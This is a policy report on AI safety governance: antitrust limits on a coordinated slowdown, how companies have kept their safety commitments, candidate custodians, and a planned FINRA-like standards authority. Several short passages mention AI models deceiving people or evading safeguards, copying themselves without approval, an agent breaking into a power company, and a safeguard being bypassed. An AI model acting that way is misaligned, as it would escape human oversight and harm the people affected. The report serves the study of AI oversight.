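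It would be legally safer to publish which developers had completed the tests and let each customer decide what to do. If the developers instead agreed to withhold computing power or data from a company that refused the tests, that company could sue them for an illegal boycott.

No internal rule can make an otherwise illegal slowdown lawful. The developers would need one of the stronger kinds of official protection described below.

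| Protection | What it covers | Effect on lawsuits by customers or states |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance from the agencies | Types of conduct the agencies do not expect to challenge | Judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it |
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's present intentions about one described plan | Much the same |
| Voluntary agreement under an emergency statute | Conduct within a plan the government has approved | Gives the companies a defence |
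| Exemption passed by Congress | The conduct named in the statute | Can block them, if Congress says so |
| Law that imposes the limit | Conduct the law requires | Companies can obey without agreeing on anything |

The emergency route has a recent precedent. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic and gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

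Informal encouragement from officials does not give firms immunity from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that such approval did not protect them, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

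On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wanted developers to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's models. Anthropic could do this without consulting anyone. But he wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common limits, perhaps including one on the computing power used for training. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

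Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that he cited cooperation among airlines as a precedent. His disagreement with Amodei is smaller than it sounds, because the talks seemed to concern safety work, not a slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

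It is unclear what the companies have asked for in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But Stanley Woodward, who oversees competition cases at the Justice Department, said on 17 September that no leading developer had asked his office for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any that did, and said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement on cyber threats.

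The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accused the companies of "moat digging", or trying to keep out new rivals. Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. One of them, Jonathan Kanter, said genuine safety cooperation did not need one "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

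Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He wanted governments to lead, in consultation with industry.

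Gomez and the companies he competes with all have an interest in the outcome. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held" and that the leading developers were also commercially vulnerable. A Mozilla report in September put them only about four months ahead of open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. A slowdown that bound everybody would preserve that lead, while rivals would find it easier to catch up if only the leaders were bound.

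On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, the four companies illegally agreed to slow down. The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

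The subscribers will need to show an agreement, and public praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one. They must also show that they lost something. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search, because the consumers offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would face a similar problem in proving what a faster ChatGPT or Claude programme would have given them. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend and may discourage the developers from discussing limits at all.

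### The charge of regulatory capture

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress require audits, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. An Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem within the United States.

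David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but companies with many small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion but 10% for one that brings in $50 million.

Sacks's complaint of regulatory capture differs from Gomez's charge of a cartel. Members of a cartel restrain themselves and their customers pay for it, while captured rules mainly burden outsiders. Legislation therefore answers the cartel charge but makes the capture charge more serious. Congress could spare most small companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models, but it would then have to accept some risk from smaller models, whose safeguards users can remove.

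### Guidance and legislation by December 2026

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidelines. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed special treatment for any industry, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. These attorneys general can bring their own cases whatever the federal agencies decide.

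By early December neither agency appeared to have issued a safe harbour for AI safety agreements. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes. However, *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reported that the department has resumed issuing business review letters. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, and several thought such letters or other guidance would help.

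US Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models. Bloomberg reported that it had become part of the annual defence bill, whose final contents lawmakers were still negotiating at the end of November. As described, the exemption would cover warnings but not an agreement to slow down. Wider proposals for compulsory audits and testing had not become law either, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

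In the meantime a developer can still slow down alone, as Anthropic says it did by delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Announcing that it will keep doing so only if a rival joins could be risky, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts that had used an investor call to tell its only rival how their price war could end.

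## Who looks after AI safety norms now?

Most frontier developers have made several promises since 2023 to test their own models, and they need no exemption from competition law to make such promises. They usually made them at a summit or in a document of their own, and in most cases nobody took responsibility for checking later whether they were kept.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness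 in China*, 2025). The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

The British government keeps the text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on a web page, which officials last updated on 7 February 2025 to add the later signatories. But nobody has the job of interpreting the text. The companies must assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and each company decides for itself when that is appropriate.

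The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host pays for its own and chooses the theme. Britain's summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about safety. France called its summit the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Participating governments have also changed their positions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not sign the one in Seoul, and signed again in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to. A host has little reason to use its own summit to ask whether companies kept a promise they made to another government.

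### How well the companies have kept them

No government appears to have published a list of the companies that met the Paris deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published its own list about a week after the summit. It concluded that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have. According to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six others had published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline,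 60% of the signatories had done what they promised.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practice from all twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk the company would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

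These scores are low partly because the comparison is demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to write their procedures. The scores also measure only what a company has written down, so a developer could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while protecting its models carefully. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had by then promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

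An earlier set of promises had similar problems. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. Some companies may have protected their weights well but not described how, for fear of helping thieves. That is a good reason to have an inspector who can check in private.

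All these counts came from non-profits and academics whom no party to the commitments had appointed. These groups do for AI roughly what Landmine Monitor does for the mine ban, but with much less information. A researcher can visit a minefield, whereas outsiders who study AI developers mostly have to rely on what the developers publish.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. In it, the company promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular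 risk reports.

Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses the influence it hoped to use for safety. Few companies could keep a promise to follow a rule forever if their competitors did not follow it too.

But if every developer adopts the new condition, at most one would ever have to pause, because at most one of five developers can have a significant lead over all the others. If the top two are level, none would. A few months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let them all weaken their standards together.

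Anthropic changed the policy under its own rules, with its board's approval. Nobody else could vote on the change or delay it. Campaigners who had quoted the pledge, and employees who may have joined because of it, had no standing to object. If a separate custodian had held the text, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pledge, as Finland withdrew from the mine ban. But it would have had to give notice, and the pledge would have stayed in force for anyone else who had made it.

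The new policy may also conflict with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. A critic could say that Anthropic promised in Seoul not to develop a model at all if it could not make the risk tolerable, regardless of who was ahead. Anthropic could answer that the commitments let each company set its own thresholds and take its circumstances into account. Both readings are reasonable, and no one has the authority to choose between them.

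Dropping a pledge doesn't prove that a company will behave worse. Anthropic's later six-week delay, for example, was voluntary. Anthropic was also more open than some rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their frameworks without explaining why, and that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so companies can dismiss its grades more easily than those of a body they helped to choose.

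Governments have started to take over part of this work. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to its AI Office. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation. California also requires a developer to publish its reasons when it makes an important change to its framework. These rules are useful, but the threat of fines gives a company's lawyers a reason to write a weaker framework, with fewer commitments that the company could be fined for breaking.

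### The statement, the accord and the principles of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known text of the summer. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. The statement calls for a norm but commits its signatories to nothing, so there is no conduct to monitor. It also has no obvious custodian. In September Amodei called his own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and readers could easily attribute his proposals to all 1,171 signatories, most of whom had only asked the government to support the development of tools.

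President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The one-page accord commits its signatories to four layers of protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
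- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

The company runs three of these layers and chooses who provides the other. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. Gujarat's factories also chose their own auditors under the old system, and the auditors underreported pollution. An AI company has a board committee watching its auditor, which most of those factories presumably lacked, but the committee's members are also directors of the company.

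Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise competition-law problems. In November the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities. It could in principle look after the accord, but it would be an odd choice for a neutral custodian. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, and that its purpose is to keep America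 ahead. One of its four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who accused the companies of "moat digging".

The Dumfries House Principles are broader than the accord and even harder to check. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation coordinated the drafting that followed. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten:

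1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense, so developers must rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and people, companies and states must answer for how they use it.
5. Humans must remain responsible for the gravest decisions, such as those to kill, to convict or to deny someone medical care or freedom.
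6. The principles apply in both the physical and the digital world.
7. AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design, without manipulation or deceit.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to the young and the disadvantaged.

Only the second and fifth principles come close to rules an inspector could apply, and even then someone would have to define a rigorous test. This seems deliberate. The foundation said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis praised them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. The companies have very different interests, and they were able to agree on the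 text within three months partly because it rules out so little.

The Ditchley Foundation has some of what a custodian needs. It dates from 1958, is a legal entity with its own staff, and does not depend on any one founder. Its director, James Arroyo, said it would keep supporting international efforts with its partners, but he did not mention checking on the companies (LBC, *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*). Its practices suit a convener better than a custodian. The programme for an earlier meeting, Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), reminds participants that they may never reveal who said what. That rule helps rivals speak frankly, but a body that reports on compliance has to name companies.

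Britain may try to build on the principles in 2027, when it chairs the Group of 20 large economies. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group's leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November. The United States and China both belong to the group, which is an advantage over the Dumfries House meetings. But the group has no permanent secretariat, and Britain's year as chair will end soon after the Manchester meeting.

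### The companies' associations

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has permanent staff and writes technical papers on topics such as risk thresholds. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. This makes it the only candidate here that already handles private safety information from several frontier developers.

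The forum is still a trade association. Its members fund it and supply its directors, and it does not publish reports on whether each member has followed its own framework. If it tried to, it would be in much the same position as the chemical industry's association was with Responsible Care. The forum could help a custodian by agreeing on common definitions, as long as someone else applied them.

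The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016, tried to be broader by giving charities and academics seats alongside the companies. In 2020 it lost two members that had made it more representative. Baidu, its first Chinese member, left after less than two years, reportedly because of the cost. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned that October, saying it had seen no sign of the Partnership changing how its corporate members behaved. It also disagreed with other members about whether to ban facial recognition.

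The Partnership on AI still publishes guidelines and convenes a wide range of groups. But Access Now's complaint is serious for any custodian. A campaign group that joins lends the body some of its reputation, and gets nothing in return if the companies do not change. The Partnership could not compel the companies to change, and it depended on their money.

### Scientists and reporting schemes

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, loosely modelled on those of the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, has chaired it from the start. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) a year later. The 2026 report cites the studies by Wang and Stelling and their colleagues, and so gives governments evidence about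 the companies' promises that they might otherwise have missed.

The International AI Safety Report summarises research. Its writers do not look after a text that companies have signed, or rule on anyone's conduct. The project also depends heavily on its chair, Yoshua Bengio, whose reputation helps to attract authors, and on the British government, which provides the secretariat. The Christchurch Call relied on Jacinda Ardern and the New Zealand government in a similar way.

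The United Nations has set up a more permanent rival, or perhaps a successor. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is the most widely representative candidate because its members come from every region and no more than two may share a nationality. However, its mandate is to assess the science without telling governments what to do, and it has no right to inspect companies. It will also have to work without the support of the United States, where most frontier developers operate.

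The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, comes closer to monitoring. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, and in 2025 the OECD started to collect answers to a common questionnaire about it. About twenty organisations sent in the first reports, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and its wording settles some questions of interpretation in advance. But the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. Responsible Care began the same way, with each chemical company assessing itself.

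### Government institutes

Staff at government institutes test models directly, which the OECD cannot do. Britain set up the first institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States followed within days. Developers have given both early access to models.

The American centre lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April after less than a week in the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed him once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says the administration has not explained why. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

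The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had since changed its name again and stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this would give the centre more influence and money, while others feared politicians would soften its findings. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

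Burns's removal shows how hard it is to staff such a body when so many qualified people have worked for a developer. The White House may have been reasonably worried about a conflict of interest, particularly as it was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. But if officials disqualify a director over a former employer only when they dislike that company, rival developers will see the decision as evidence of the officials' bias more than the director's.

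A fixed term and protection from dismissal would help. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to make the centre permanent by law. That would protect its existence but not necessarily its independence from the president, and it would not make the centre neutral between countries. The centre has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to accept its verdicts while American officials are considering restrictions on Chinese models.

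### How the candidates compare

No candidate performs all five of a custodian's tasks. The table also includes the governments and companies that now keep the main texts, but leaves out *Pacing the Frontier*, which has no known custodian.

| Keeper or candidate | Holds a text | Convenes | Interprets | Monitors | Decides good standing | Main payer | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
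| Summit hosts (Seoul commitments) | Yes, through Britain | Yes, with a new host each time | No | No | No | Host government | Three signed |
| Each developer (own framework) | Yes, and can rewrite it | No | Yes, for itself | Itself | No | The developer | None of the three signatories had published by late 2025 |
| White House (accord) | Yes | Companies are to meet | No | No plan announced | No | Companies pay for their own controls | None |
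| Ditchley Foundation (principles) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Charitable funds | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical papers | Yes | In part | No | Only over membership | Members | None |
| Partnership on AI | Guidelines | Yes | In part | No | Only over membership | Companies and foundations | Baidu left in 2020 |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Scientists | No | Research, not companies | No | Britain | Scientists only |
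| Government institutes | No | Yes | In part | Tests of models | No | Own government | China has separate bodies |
| OECD | Questionnaire | Yes | In part | Unchecked self-reports | No | Member states | None in the first round |
| UN scientific panel | No | Scientists | No | Research, not companies | No | UN and donors | Scientists only |

The largest gap is in the column on good standing. A company can sign the Seoul commitments, publish nothing and still appear on the British government's list. Several of these bodies working together would fill other gaps. For example, the OECD could collect the companies' reports and a government institute could check a sample of them. But each body would need permission to share what it learned, and someone would still have to act on the findings.

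### Chinese developers and the two governments

The people who drafted the Seoul commitments knew they needed Chinese signatures. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that they approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed at first. MiniMax and 01.AI followed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the Chinese government. The two sets are very similar, so the companies' stated intentions differ less than the membership lists suggest. But a different body looks after each set, and no one has the job of comparing how each side applies its commitments.

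China's role at Dumfries House is uncertain. Buckingham Palace confirmed that the country was represented in September but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). A Chinese diplomat's attendance would be useful but would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba to the principles.

Scientists from the two countries have had more success. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, the foundation's country house near Oxford, and have continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who also holds the Turing Award, are among the conveners. In Beijing in 2024 the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

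Like Pugwash, these dialogues let each government hear from scientists it already trusts. The scientists can propose red lines but cannot find out whether a company has crossed one. Much of this work also relies on the same few people, such as Bengio, who has taken part in both the dialogues and the international report.

Governments can do more if they want to. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify it. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while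 China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could prevent dangerous misunderstandings, such as Beijing mistaking an American AI agent's break-in at a Chinese power company for a deliberate attack. But the channel connects two governments, and each would decide what to tell the other. If a developer in Hangzhou wanted to know whether its rivals in San Francisco had waited for outside tests, it would have to rely on the US government's word.

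## Could the industry's planned standards authority be neutral?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could fill some of these gaps. As reported so far, it would be independent of the US government but not of the three companies, which are designing it, are looking for its first chief executive and will probably pay for most of its work. It could still become neutral, but only under rules that the companies have not announced.

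### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, he proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test the most capable AI models before their release. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from. Weaker models, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

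At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before releasing it. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. It would write these tests with the developers' help, then build enough expertise to write secret ones that nobody could train a model to pass. Once the tests proved reliable, the United States would require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

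Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading experts and pay for a lot of computing power. His essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The idea of an independent majority comes from an interview, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), in which he imagined a board with several winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He also wanted the body to answer to the US government and hoped it could start work before the end of the year.

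Developers had a practical reason to like the plan, since a published test would have been more predictable than the government's response to Anthropic's models in June. The Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that month, days after their launch. TechCentral, a South African news site, recounts that Amazon researchers had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor, but it had to disable both models worldwide for about two weeks while it negotiated with officials who had no established procedure. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's plan within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction, but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

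### How government oversight fell away

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, the financial regulator. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had made little headway.

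Some of the resistance came from inside the industry. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* cites unnamed people who said Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had raised concerns with President Trump about one plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. Musk had publicly called Hassabis's framework "thoughtful" in July. The article also describes a long dispute among Trump's advisers. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted more scrutiny of AI, while David Sacks had persuaded Trump in May to scrap an earlier order on government review of models. In mid-September, Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a strong and smart president.

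Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile been meeting as a working group since July, according to etnet's Hong Kong report *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). They wanted federal oversight at first and carried on without it after the White House effort stalled. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without government support.

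The three companies asked for an overseer and did not get one, which counts against the suggestion, sometimes made by their critics, that they chose self-regulation to avoid the government. But their motives don't change the result for anyone who has to decide whether to trust the authority's rulings.

### What the companies plan, and its status in December

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the companies' plan to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier that it was working with the other two on such a body, according to The Straits Times. The project therefore certainly exists, but its name and timetable are less certain because they come from unnamed people.

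One news aggregator later claimed that the authority had formally launched in October, but it appears that none of the three companies has announced a launch and no major news organisation has reported one. An Axios column reposted by Ya Libnan found "no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. As of early December 2026, the authority is best treated as a plan whose first target date is near but has not passed.

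The planned authority is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, adds that it would turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable criteria. That would be an improvement, since each developer now interprets its own promises.

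Prothom Alo reported that the companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or only write the standards. If it only writes them, its success will depend on the auditors and on whether developers are allowed to choose a lenient one. If it does the testing, it will need far more money and access to unreleased models, so it will have more to lose by annoying a developer.

They had also approached possible chief executives. One was Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Another was Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Both know Washington well, but the opposing party might doubt either one's fairness. The order of appointments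 is a bigger problem. If the companies hire the chief executive first, that person will probably help choose the directors who are supposed to supervise their work.

### How FINRA works

The planned authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit whose power depends heavily on federal law. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. One such association registered in 1939 and merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

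Since 1983 federal law has required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one available. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. A firm that refuses to pay can lose its membership and with it most of its business.

FINRA's board has in recent years had 11 public members, 10 industry members and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry members, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, and the board appoints the public members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July by three former government and policy specialists, warns that having more public than industry members may not be enough. Public members can develop conflicts of interest over time, and the board may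 drift from public priorities even if the balance of seats stays the same.

When FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm of breaking the rules, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can remove its directors for misconduct.

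FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not uncover the enormous fraud he ran from the same company, partly because his investment advice fell outside their authority. An AI authority that examined only the models developers planned to sell could similarly miss dangerous models they kept in-house.

| | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | None |
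| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Voluntary |
| Fees | Members must pay | Not announced, though Hassabis expected industry to pay most |
| Board | More public than industry members | Not announced, though Hassabis wanted an independent majority |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | Internal council, then the SEC and the courts | Not announced |
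| Regulator above it | SEC | None |

### The Alpine Securities case

A lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, shows why the missing regulator would matter more if testing became compulsory. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had taken customers' money through unreasonable fees, and ordered its expulsion. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of ignoring an order to stop and opened a faster case that could have expelled it immediately. In its lawsuit, Alpine argued that FINRA, a private organisation, was using government power without enough government control.

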